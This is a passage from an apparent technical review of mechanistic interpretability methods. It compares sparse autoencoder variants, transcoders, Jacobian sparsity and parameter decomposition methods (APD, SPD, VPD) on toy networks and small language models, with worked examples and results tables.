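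$M$ no longer contains the information about which later unit responds to which direction, but the Jacobian $J$ does. With colour and shape as axes, $J$ has two non-zero entries, both equal to 1, so their absolute values add up to 2. With the diagonals as axes, it has four entries of size 0.71, and their absolute values add up to 2.83. A method that favours sparse connections would therefore choose colour and shape.

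### Autoencoders trained on the output

Learned dictionaries can have more entries than a layer has dimensions, and researchers can include information about later layers in their training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this by changing what an autoencoder has to reproduce. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's output, ran the rest of the frozen model, and trained the autoencoder to keep the model's predictions the same:

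$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the autoencoder in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty on the dictionary's activations $z$. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder's loss, this loss does not fall when the autoencoder represents information that later layers don't use.

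Three autoencoders for the middle of GPT-2 Small worsened its predictions by similar amounts. The third was also trained to match the activations of later layers.

| Training objective | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

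With the same number of active entries, both new autoencoders increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary one did. A good part of an ordinary dictionary therefore seems to describe variation that matters little to GPT-2's predictions. Training the new autoencoders took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary one more data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably reduce the difference in loss.

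An autoencoder can match a network's output without preserving how the network normally computes it. In the toy network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, the output is twice the second value plus the third. An autoencoder could replace these values with $(0, x/2, 0)$ and get exactly the right output from the second neuron, which is always zero in normal runs. The sparsity penalty even favors this replacement, because for a positive $x$, an entry for the second neuron needs a strength of only $x/2$, while an entry for the third needs $x$.

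Braun and colleagues saw signs of this problem in GPT-2. With the output-matching autoencoder in place, activations in every later layer were much further from their normal values than with the ordinary autoencoder. Two output-matching autoencoders trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features, although a unit of the model shouldn't depend on how an autoencoder was initialised.

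Their remedy was to add a penalty for changing the activations $a_k$ of each layer $k$ after the autoencoder's layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \beta \sum_{k > \ell} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a_k \rVert_2^2$$

With the extra penalty, later activations stayed about as close to normal as with an ordinary autoencoder, and the features became similar across training runs. But in the toy network the penalty would be zero, because the only later activation is the output, which already matches. The penalty also rewards the autoencoder for preserving anything that later layers carry along, even if they never use it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour features that matter less to the output.

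Explaining more of a model's performance also doesn't make each feature more influential. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations along the features of different autoencoders and found that features from end-to-end training affected the output no more than features from ordinary training. Autoencoders with fewer active entries had more influential features, so a feature's measured influence depends partly on how sparse the researcher makes the autoencoder.

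### Using gradients to choose entries

An ordinary autoencoder treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. But in *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the size of a disturbance to GPT-2's activations correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss. The effects of disturbances in different directions differed by up to three orders of magnitude. The gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small disturbances in later layers.

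They therefore used the gradient to decide which dictionary entries to activate. Their starting point was an autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ entries with the largest values $z_i$. Their version keeps the $k$ entries with the largest values of

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L} \rvert\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the entry's direction, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and $\beta$ is 100,000. Suppose there is room for one entry. The first candidate has a value of 5 and a gradient term of 0.000001, so its score is 5 × 1.1 = 5.5. The second has a value of only 2 but a gradient term of 0.00002, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6, and the autoencoder keeps it. Training still minimises the ordinary reconstruction error, but the dictionary has to do so with entries that affect the loss.

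On average, steering along these features raised the probability of their associated tokens over five times as much as steering along ordinary features did, and raised the probability of other tokens less. The most influential features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong. The average improved mainly because the new dictionary had fewer features that did nothing. Human raters found both dictionaries similarly interpretable.

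This test favours features that act directly on the output, because Olmo and colleagues identified each feature's tokens by multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix. A feature that only prepares information for a later layer would do badly. The selection rule also depends on the model's loss, which depends on the next token in the text. The rule can therefore select different entries for two identical activations if their texts continue differently, even though the next token isn't available to the model when it computes the activation.

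### Transcoders and sparse connections

A transcoder is an MLP trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. It is much wider than the original layer, and its hidden layer is sparse. It doesn't have to represent the nine by-products in the $x^2$ example, because they don't appear in the original layer's output. But it would still need several of its own ReLU entries to approximate $x^2$, and its training doesn't show whether later layers use the result.

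Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a transcoder's entry shows that an MLP does some computation related to a concept, but not which input features went into which output features. They train two autoencoders together, one on the MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, and penalise the connections between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \lvert J_{ij} \rvert$$

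$J_{ij}$ is the derivative, through the MLP, of output entry $i$ with respect to input entry $j$. One batch of training data has about a trillion of these derivatives. But each autoencoder activates only $k = 32$ entries per token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 derivatives matter per token. Computing only these, training the pair takes about as long as training two ordinary autoencoders.

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. At a suitable setting of $\lambda$, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary autoencoders, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and interpretability scores were about the same. They also repeated the experiment on models with random weights. Interpretability scores had failed to separate trained from random networks in the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested. Jacobian sparsity did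 separate them, which makes it better evidence of learned structure than a readable label. Jacobians were substantially sparser in trained networks, even with ordinary autoencoders, and the new training improved sparsity more in trained networks than in random ones.

It doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing a basis. In the colour-and-shape example, sparse connections favoured the right axes because the two later units were fixed, but here the output dictionary is also learned. If the layer were linear and both dictionaries used the diagonals, each input entry would again connect to exactly one output entry. Only the layer's nonlinearity or the requirement that few entries be active at once could rule out the diagonals, and that requirement can favour combinations, as it did in the colour-and-shape example.

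The two reconstruction terms still reward the autoencoders for representing information that the MLP ignores. A dictionary entry for such information should be easy to spot because its derivatives will be close to zero. But an entry in the output dictionary can have strong connections to the input even if no later layer uses it, because the method covers only one MLP at a time.

### Small changes and large ones

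All the derivative-based methods assume that the response to a small change predicts the response to a large one. That assumption fails when a unit is saturated, like the logistic unit that two redundant neurons held at 0.9997. Its slope there is only 0.0003, so the derivative predicts that removing both neurons will lower its value by 0.003, but the value falls by 0.5.

A direction can even determine the output completely and still have a derivative of zero on every ordinary input. Suppose a quantity $u$ is always either 0 or 1, and later layers compute

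$$5\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.6)].$$

The result is 0 for any $u$ below 0.4 and 1 for any $u$ above 0.6. Swapping $u$ from 0 to 1 always changes the output, but a small change at either value has no effect, so $M$ is zero and a ranking by sensitivity would discard $u$. A network might well learn a function like this, because it removes small errors in $u$.

Language models show a milder version of this behaviour. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, proposed that real activations should resist small disturbances, so that the output stays nearly flat at first as the disturbance grows. They called this flat region an activation plateau. *Activation Plateaus* (2025), a later study from a summer research fellowship, reports that moving gradually from one text's activation to another's can leave later layers almost unchanged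 for most of the way, with an abrupt change somewhere in the middle.

Training seems to produce these plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions with nearly constant output in trained models but none in models with random weights. The boundaries between regions were sharper in larger models and after more training. Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off. Many of these switches therefore made little difference to the output.

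A plateau can be wider in some directions than in others. According to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moving from one real activation towards another changes the output sooner than moving in a random direction. This would make sense if differences between real activations are made of features. However, Lee (2024) explains that some of the original comparisons were flawed because the directions were calculated by subtracting the original activation, so a step along them also removed part of it. The pattern may also have a less interesting explanation, since a model that handles varied text correctly can't be too sensitive to small variations and must respond to differences that change the right answer.

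Gradients can be useful despite flat regions. Olmo and colleagues found that from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the gradient was larger towards other real activations than in random directions, even when the random directions had realistic statistics. They still list plateaus as a possible weakness of their method, since the gradient inside a plateau may not predict the effect of a larger change. A result by Lindsey, cited in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), suggests that gradients do fail in this way. Ablating an autoencoder feature affected the model's performance significantly more than doubling it, whereas a gradient would predict effects of equal size because the two changes are equally large and go in opposite directions.

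The evidence for derivatives is more favourable over a single layer. When Farnik and colleagues lowered the value of an input entry by 1, a large change given a median value of 2.5, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output entry almost exactly for 97.7% of the pairs they tested. Derivatives are probably less reliable over longer distances. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that plateaus become more pronounced as the distance between the disturbance and the measurement grows, and that models are more sensitive in some directions than in others.

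A derivative over one layer is fairly trustworthy but doesn't show whether the effect reaches the output. A derivative taken all the way to the output is more likely to be close to zero even where a larger change would matter. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried measuring sensitivity at the final layer instead of the next one and got similar results on the two small transformers they used, so the choice of distance may not matter much in small models. Larger changes, such as swapping in the value from another input, avoid the problem of near-zero derivatives, but they require a direction to swap along, and these methods were supposed to find that direction.

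## Defining mechanisms in the weights first

Parameter decomposition reverses the usual order. It first splits a network's weights into mechanisms, each performing one operation that the output depends on for some inputs but not others. It then treats the quantities these mechanisms read and write as the features. Each mechanism comes with the directions it uses, so researchers don't have to search the activations for them.

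Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that the weights are the natural place to look for a network's mechanisms, because training changes only the weights and so whatever the network learns must end up in them. A mechanism may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but a single vector in the space of all weights can represent it. Suppose one such vector stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it from the weights should change the output on inputs that require that fact and have no effect on other inputs.

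They suggest defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". In the terms of Williams and colleagues, this describes a feature's content. Its vehicle is easiest to see in the simplest piece of a weight matrix, a rank-one matrix $UV^\top$, which multiplies a column vector by a row vector. Applied to an activation $a$, it gives

$$(UV^\top)a = (V \cdot a)\,U.$$

The piece reads how far the activation extends along $V$ and writes that much of $U$ to the next layer.

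Take the earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions A, B and C 120 degrees apart. Suppose a network writes three inputs along these directions, reads them back along the same directions, and applies a ReLU to each output. If $e_1$ is the vector with a one in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and $e_2$ and $e_3$ are defined likewise, the output matrix is

$$e_1A^\top + e_2B^\top + e_3C^\top.$$

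The pieces read A, B and C, so these are the features. We couldn't identify them from the sensitivity matrix $M$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, would give at most two pieces, because the matrix has rank two.

### Four requirements

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, so the definition has to state which ones count. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the components:

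1. They add up to the network's weights.
2. As few as possible are needed on any one input.
3. Every set of components that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

They regard components that meet all four as strong candidates for the network's mechanisms, but note that this assumes networks outside toy settings have such mechanisms.

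The three pieces above meet the requirements when only one input is on at a time. If only the first input is on, the pieces give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first piece is needed. Removing half of the second piece changes its value from −0.5 to −0.25, and removing all of it gives 0, but the output after the ReLU is zero in every case. The same is true of the third piece, so the two can be partly or fully removed in any combination.

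The second piece has a nonzero activation even though the output doesn't depend on that piece. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore distinguishes a piece's activation, which measures how strongly it responds, from its causal importance, which measures how much the output depends on it.

Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component. Limiting pieces to rank one helps, but two mechanisms that write the same direction can still merge:

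$$UV_1^\top + UV_2^\top = U(V_1 + V_2)^\top.$$

Suppose one piece responds to cats, another to cars, and no input contains both. If the two are merged, the new piece is needed whenever either original would have been, so the number of pieces needed per input stays the same. Braun and colleagues had expected their approach to find separate cat and car mechanisms unless the network really had a mechanism for "cat or car", but neither a low rank nor a low count of needed pieces guarantees this. In practice, some pieces seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether they read a positive or a negative value.

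The 2026 paper therefore adds a penalty on pieces that are needed often. For a piece that is fully needed on $n$ inputs in a batch, the penalty is $n\log_2(1+n)$, apart from a constant factor. A merged piece needed on eight inputs has a penalty of 25.4, while separate cat and car pieces needed on four inputs each have a combined penalty of 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues say this works well enough in practice but that they lack a principled measure of how simple a component is.

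### Why every combination has to work

The third requirement is needed because a lookup table would pass a weaker test. For a given input, that test would remove all the unneeded components together and check that the output stays the same.

A network with a single weight, 2, doubles its input. If we study only the inputs 1, 2 and 3, we can split the network into one component with weight 2 for each input and a fourth with weight −4. The components add up to $2 + 2 + 2 - 4 = 2$, as required. On each input, we mark only that input's own component as needed, and this component alone gives the right output. Every component is as simple as the network itself.

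These components don't describe how the network works, because the network uses the same weight for every input. The component for input 2 is supposedly unneeded on input 1, but leaving it in raises the total weight to 4, so the output is 4 instead of 2.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a general way to build a decomposition that fits the training inputs but won't generalise to new ones. For every training input, we invent a low-rank component that reproduces the network's output on that input, and mark it as needed only there. We then add one component, never marked as needed, so that the components sum to the network's weights. We can do this without looking inside the network. Requiring the output to stay the same whichever unneeded components are included rules out this construction, because each component would have to leave the computation undisturbed on every input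 where it isn't needed.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If the components in set $S_1$ explain the output on one input and those in $S_2$ explain it on another, then the network with the components in both sets must give the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, combining two explanations makes both fail. In principle, researchers could start with individual inputs and build up to an account of the whole network.

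However, the requirement may be too strict if taken literally. Suppose 1,000 unneeded components each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing them all leaves the score unchanged, but removing only those that raise it lowers the score by 5. We should expect small effects like these when mechanisms share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, and suggest considering which ablations researchers will want to perform. This is sensible, but it makes what counts as a mechanism depend partly on the researchers' purposes.

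### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The earliest of these methods, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, had no requirement about combinations. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) works as follows:

1. Create many components, each as large as the whole network, and train them to add up to its weights.
2. On each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output.
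3. Add up only the highest-scoring components, run the network with these weights alone, and train them to reproduce the original output.
4. Penalise components that use more ranks or layers than they need.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of toy network. One was the standard toy model of superposition, which compresses several inputs into fewer dimensions and then recovers them, like the example with A, B and C. APD found one component per input. The direction each component wrote to was almost exactly right, but its weights were up to about 10% too small.

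Another network had to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function had to share neurons with others. APD again found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues turned on a single input and removed half the components at random, the output hardly changed as long as that input's component remained, but the error was large if it was removed. Some components also carried part of a second function, so the separation wasn't complete.

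The last network's 50 neurons were divided between two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions. A sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer could not have represented such a mechanism as one unit.

APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on how many components the researchers chose to keep per input. Nobody would know the right number in advance for a real network. The gradients were also unreliable when units were saturated, as in other derivative-based methods.

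### Causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradients and tested components by removing them. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, possibly more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. On every input $x$, each subcomponent $c$ gets a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which sets a lower limit on how far it can be scaled down:

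$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top.$$

The network with weights $W'$ must give approximately the same output as the original for all values of $r_c$ between 0 and 1. We can remove any fraction of a subcomponent with importance 0, up to 5% of one with importance 0.95, and none of one with importance 1.

Nobody can test every combination, so SPD draws each $r_c$ at random, which makes the mask $m_c$ a random number between the importance value and 1. It runs the network with the masked weights and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the original output. In the toy experiments, a small separate network for each subcomponent predicts its importance from $V_c \cdot a$, the value that subcomponent reads. These small networks could pass the test perfectly by always predicting 1, so training also penalises $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, with $p > 0$.

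If the masks were equal to the importance values, each input would test only one combination, and the lookup table would pass. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that random masks also let training correct an importance wrongly set to 0, because the subcomponent is still switched on sometimes.

Splitting a needed subcomponent in two doubles the importance penalty, because both halves are still necessary for the output. A sparse autoencoder that penalizes squared values, by contrast, can halve its penalty by splitting an entry of strength 1 into two entries of strength 0.5.

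Since the method removes weights, it requires no replacement value for activations. But scaling weights to zero is a choice too. In the network that outputs $u + c$, with $c$ always 5, a piece of the weights that writes $c$ would count as needed on every input, as it would under zero ablation. (Neither APD nor SPD decomposes biases, the constants that layers add, and both treat them as always needed.)

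### What the methods recovered

In the table, direction is the average cosine similarity with the network's true weight vectors, and length is the average size relative to those vectors. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | Direction 0.998, length 0.893 | Direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | Direction 0.996, length 0.935 | Direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
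| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions, with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | One piece per input, plus two for the identity matrix |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, input weights | One component per function | One piece per function |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, output weights | About one component per function | 50 pieces that work as one |

SPD also decomposed a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, which APD had trouble decomposing. However, results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random starting point.

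Bushnaq and colleagues inserted the identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, to test whether SPD would split a simple operation into finer and finer pieces. A transcoder can always represent a linear map with more and sparser entries. But SPD's parameter components have to add up to the weights, so it found only two components, both needed on nearly every input.

The two directions these pieces read are arbitrary, however, because infinitely many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity, so the real unit is the whole plane. Individual values of $V$ and $U$ therefore can't always be features, and researchers must group the subcomponents that are always needed together before deciding what the mechanism reads. In the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by hand because they already knew the correct grouping.

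Nobody was sure beforehand how the output weights in the last row should be divided into mechanisms. APD had found a separate mechanism for each function, whereas SPD found a single one that reads all 50 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's answer is right and that APD's resulted from a poor choice of how many components to keep.

The example of three directions in the plane suggests why. Without the ReLU, an activation of A should produce outputs of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Removing the second piece changes the second output from −0.5 to 0, and the third piece matters in the same way, so all three are needed. But two rank-one pieces are enough to build the matrix, so using two that are always on requires fewer active pieces. The larger network also has no nonlinearity after its output weights, so nothing removes what unneeded pieces would add to the output.

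SPD itself split these weights into about one piece per function when the importance penalty was too strong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later traced most of this splitting to a training detail that let masks fall slightly below zero. That explanation makes the single mechanism more believable, but a researcher who didn't know what to expect could still have reported 100 features.

Christensen and Smith tested SPD on a small transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. A special token appeared twice in each sequence, and the model had to predict the token that followed it the first time. To do this, the position after the special token first stores information about the token before it, and then the final position attends to that position and copies its token's identity. An attention head has query and key matrices, which determine which positions it reads from,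 and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. SPD found exactly one subcomponent in each of these matrices, except for the second head's value matrix, where it found 11. This exception makes sense because that matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

The decomposed model reproduced the final predictions closely, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original's.

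### Combinations again

The requirements don't always separate quantities people would consider distinct. In the toy network described earlier, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in opposite directions along one axis of the hidden layer, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ do the same along the other. Suppose each output reads its own direction and applies a ReLU. We can split the output matrix into four pieces, one per output. When $x_1$ and $y_1$ are both at strength 1, we need two of these pieces.

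We can also split the matrix into four pieces, one for each pair. If the hidden activation is $(h_1, h_2)$, the piece for "$x_1$ and $y_1$" reads $h_1 + h_2$ and adds half of it to each of those two outputs. The other three do the same for their pairs with $h_1 - h_2$, $-h_1 + h_2$ and $-h_1 - h_2$. The four pieces add up to the same matrix. On the activation $(1, 1)$, the first piece gives its two outputs their correct value of 1, two others read 0, and the last writes only negative values, which the ReLU removes. The pairs fit the requirements better because only one piece is needed.

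The result reverses if the strengths vary independently. The activation $(1, 0.5)$ then needs all four pair pieces, but only two pieces of the original split. Autoencoders trained on this hidden layer still learned the pairs, so using the output weights helps in this case, but not when the strengths are always equal.

### A gradient-based alternative

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, also look for directions in weight space, but they decompose gradients instead of the weights. For each input $x_i$, their method (L3D) picks the output $y_r$ from another random input and computes

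$$\nabla_W D(f(x_i, W),\, y_r),$$

where $f(x_i, W)$ is the network's output and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. This gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the output towards or away from $y_r$. L3D then learns a set of low-rank weight directions, a few of which should be enough to rebuild the gradient for any pair.

On the toy model with five inputs in two dimensions, L3D found the direction for each input, with a reconstruction error of 19%. A second network computed mixtures of ten inputs, so its mechanisms shared weights. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. From these directions, Chrisman and colleagues recovered mixing coefficients that correlated closely with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). When 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five, L3D found a direction for each group. The hardest case was a network with four hidden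 layers that squared five inputs. L3D still separated the inputs but left an error of 32%, partly because its settings allowed less than one direction per sample on average.

These directions are useful for editing. Moving the squaring network's weights along one of them mainly changed the output for the corresponding input, even for fairly large moves. In a first trial on one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model, many directions seemed interpretable, but the error was 40%.

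L3D's directions don't have to add up to the weights, which makes them weaker candidates for mechanisms. Suppose an output is $wx$ and the weight $w$ is zero. The gradient with respect to $w$ is usually not zero, because changing $w$ would change the output. L3D could report a connection that the network doesn't have, whereas SPD would have nothing there to remove. L3D can also miss a mechanism whose effect has saturated. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on small changes being a good guide to large ones, and suspect that this holds in current networks because they have more weights than they need.

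### Cancelling and redundant parts

The four small networks from the discussion of ablation are a good test of causal importance. Suppose separate components write $a$ and $b$, and let $m_a$ and $m_b$ be their masks when $x = 1$. A mask can take any value from 0 to 1 if its component has importance 0, but must equal 1 if the component has importance 1. The output must stay at its normal value for every permitted pair of masks.

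| Network | Normal output | Output with masks | Cheapest marking that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cancelling | 0 | $m_a - m_b$ | Both important |
| Erasure | 0 | $m_a(1 - m_b)$ | Only $b$ important |
| Two copies | 1 | $\max(m_a, m_b)$ | Either one important |
| Backup | 1 | $m_a + m_b(1 - m_a)$ | Either one important |

For the cancelling pair, $m_a - m_b$ is always 0 only if both masks are fixed at 1. Removing just one component changes the output, so both count as important, even though removing them together changes nothing. A test that removed all the supposedly unneeded components at once could have classified both as unimportant.

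This verdict assumes that $a$ and $b$ belong to separate components. If they are neurons in the same layer, the weights that write them form the column $(1, -1)$, which is a single rank-one piece. Scaling this piece by $m$ gives $m - m = 0$, so it is never needed, and minimality favours this description over one with two important pieces. If the neurons are in different layers, no rank-one piece can include both. Whether a cancelling pair counts as used can therefore depend on whether its neurons share a layer. Grouping subcomponents across layers could remove the difference, but SPD tests them before grouping them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that this is stricter than testing whole components, and leaves open whether it causes serious problems in practice.

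For two copies, as in $\max(a, b)$, fixing one mask at 1 is enough. Marking both would also work, but the result would be twice as large, so minimality allows only one. The requirements don't determine which, and the choice could differ between training runs. If the copies share a layer, a single piece that writes both would be the same size as a piece that writes only one.

The penalty on frequently needed pieces, which separates cats from cars, would also favour describing two identical copies as specialised for different inputs. If the network needs the copied value on eight inputs, marking the same copy every time gives a penalty of 25.4, while marking each copy on four of them gives 18.6.

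If a network has a backup for a working part, the method might mark the dormant backup as important and the working part as unneeded. This satisfies the rule because the backup takes over when the working part is removed, but it misdescribes what the undamaged network computes.

An importance of 1 therefore doesn't imply that removing a component would change the output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues note that a component can be causally important for an output that doesn't depend on it, because other parts of the network would compensate for its removal through self-repair. The rule does guarantee that components with an importance of 0 can be removed in any combination, provided that the important ones stay.

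### Weights that no input needs

The disconnected "blue" neuron has incoming weights that make it respond to the word, but removing them never changes the output. The components must add up to all the weights, so they have to include these too. For each matrix, the 2026 method puts whatever its rank-one pieces leave out into a remainder whose causal importance is fixed at 0. The neuron's incoming weights can end up in that remainder or in a piece that isn't needed for any input. In both cases, no mechanism uses "blue", so it isn't a feature.

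Christensen and Smith warn that when researchers decompose a network on only a few examples, training may use the components that hold these leftover weights to build a new computation, one that reproduces the output with fewer components than the original. The components would still add up to the network's weights, but the ones marked as important would describe a circuit that the network doesn't use. To make this harder, they replace only a random selection of layers with decomposed weights at each step, so that a new circuit can't rely on its other parts being present.

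## Parameter decomposition applied to language models

Christensen and Smith took this precaution when they applied SPD to GPT-2 Small. They decomposed the model on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents. Two of these, in the first layer's MLP, were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and another was active only on "Woods". Removing the corresponding directions from GPT-2's own weights made the right sport much less likely but had little effect on unrelated examples. The edit broke the association in only one direction, since the edited model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

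Two sentences use very little of what a language model can do. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text and code. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. They split these 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents but did not split the embedding and unembedding matrices. Only about 10,000 subcomponents were alive at the end, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each token position.

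### Masks chosen to do damage

SPD's random masks were good enough for many toy networks, but on language models they missed serious faults. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds others chosen to do as much damage as possible. A training step works roughly like this:

1. A separate transformer predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every position.
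2. The model runs with random masks between $g_c$ and 1.
3. The model runs again with masks that an adversary has adjusted by gradient ascent. They have to stay within the same limits, but the adversary tries to push the output as far as possible from the original model's.
4. Training changes the subcomponents and the importance values to reduce the error in both runs, along with the penalties on subcomponents that are needed too often.

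Random masks can badly underestimate the worst case. In the earlier example of 1,000 unneeded components that each shift a score by 0.01, the worst masks move the score by 5. If every mask is a random number between 0 and 1, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.09. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, they could find masks that made the model worse than random guessing while altering only supposedly unneeded subcomponents.

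An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test, because it could tune its masks to the quirks of a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore carry its mask settings over from one batch of texts to the next during training, and require one setting per subcomponent for a whole batch during evaluation. If the direction in which each of the 1,000 components pushed the score varied independently across 100 texts, the best single set of masks would raise the average score by only about 0.4.

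### Several circuits in one matrix

A rank-one piece can still contain more than one mechanism, like the merged piece for cats and cars. A theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition motivates VPD's penalty on frequently needed pieces. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that all start from the same neurons or all end at the same neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. The ordinary penalty on importance is the same for these eight merged matrices as for the 64 separate circuits, but the frequency penalty, $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a piece needed on $n$ inputs, is lower when the circuits are separate.

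Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision needed to write down each piece. A rounding error in a piece does harm on every input that needs that piece, so the number of digits required grows with the logarithm of the number of such inputs. They admit that they chose this form largely by trial and error.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

We can test a decomposition by running the model with only some of its subcomponents and measuring how well it still predicts text. The table gives the prediction loss for several choices of subcomponents, along with the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

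| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The losses differ only slightly, but a model's loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small increase is equivalent to losing much of the training. With only the subcomponents marked as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. This result is not as bad as it sounds, because the only similar figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. But the two figures are hard to compare because they depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

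The results are worse when an adversary chooses the masks. The average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to adjust the masks, 1.35 with 40 steps, 3.84 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so some ways of removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents make the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

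### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model. Some were ordinary transcoders for one layer each, and others were cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to several layers. They then replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the standard way, to match activations. This was true for all three ways they counted parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage when the test also measures that output.

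When the transcoders were also trained on the output, VPD was no longer clearly better. Single-layer transcoders with 16 active entries raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. In that test, each transcoder received the input its MLP would normally get, as it had in training. When the transcoders received inputs altered by transcoders in earlier layers, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered inputs did badly on normal ones. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition.

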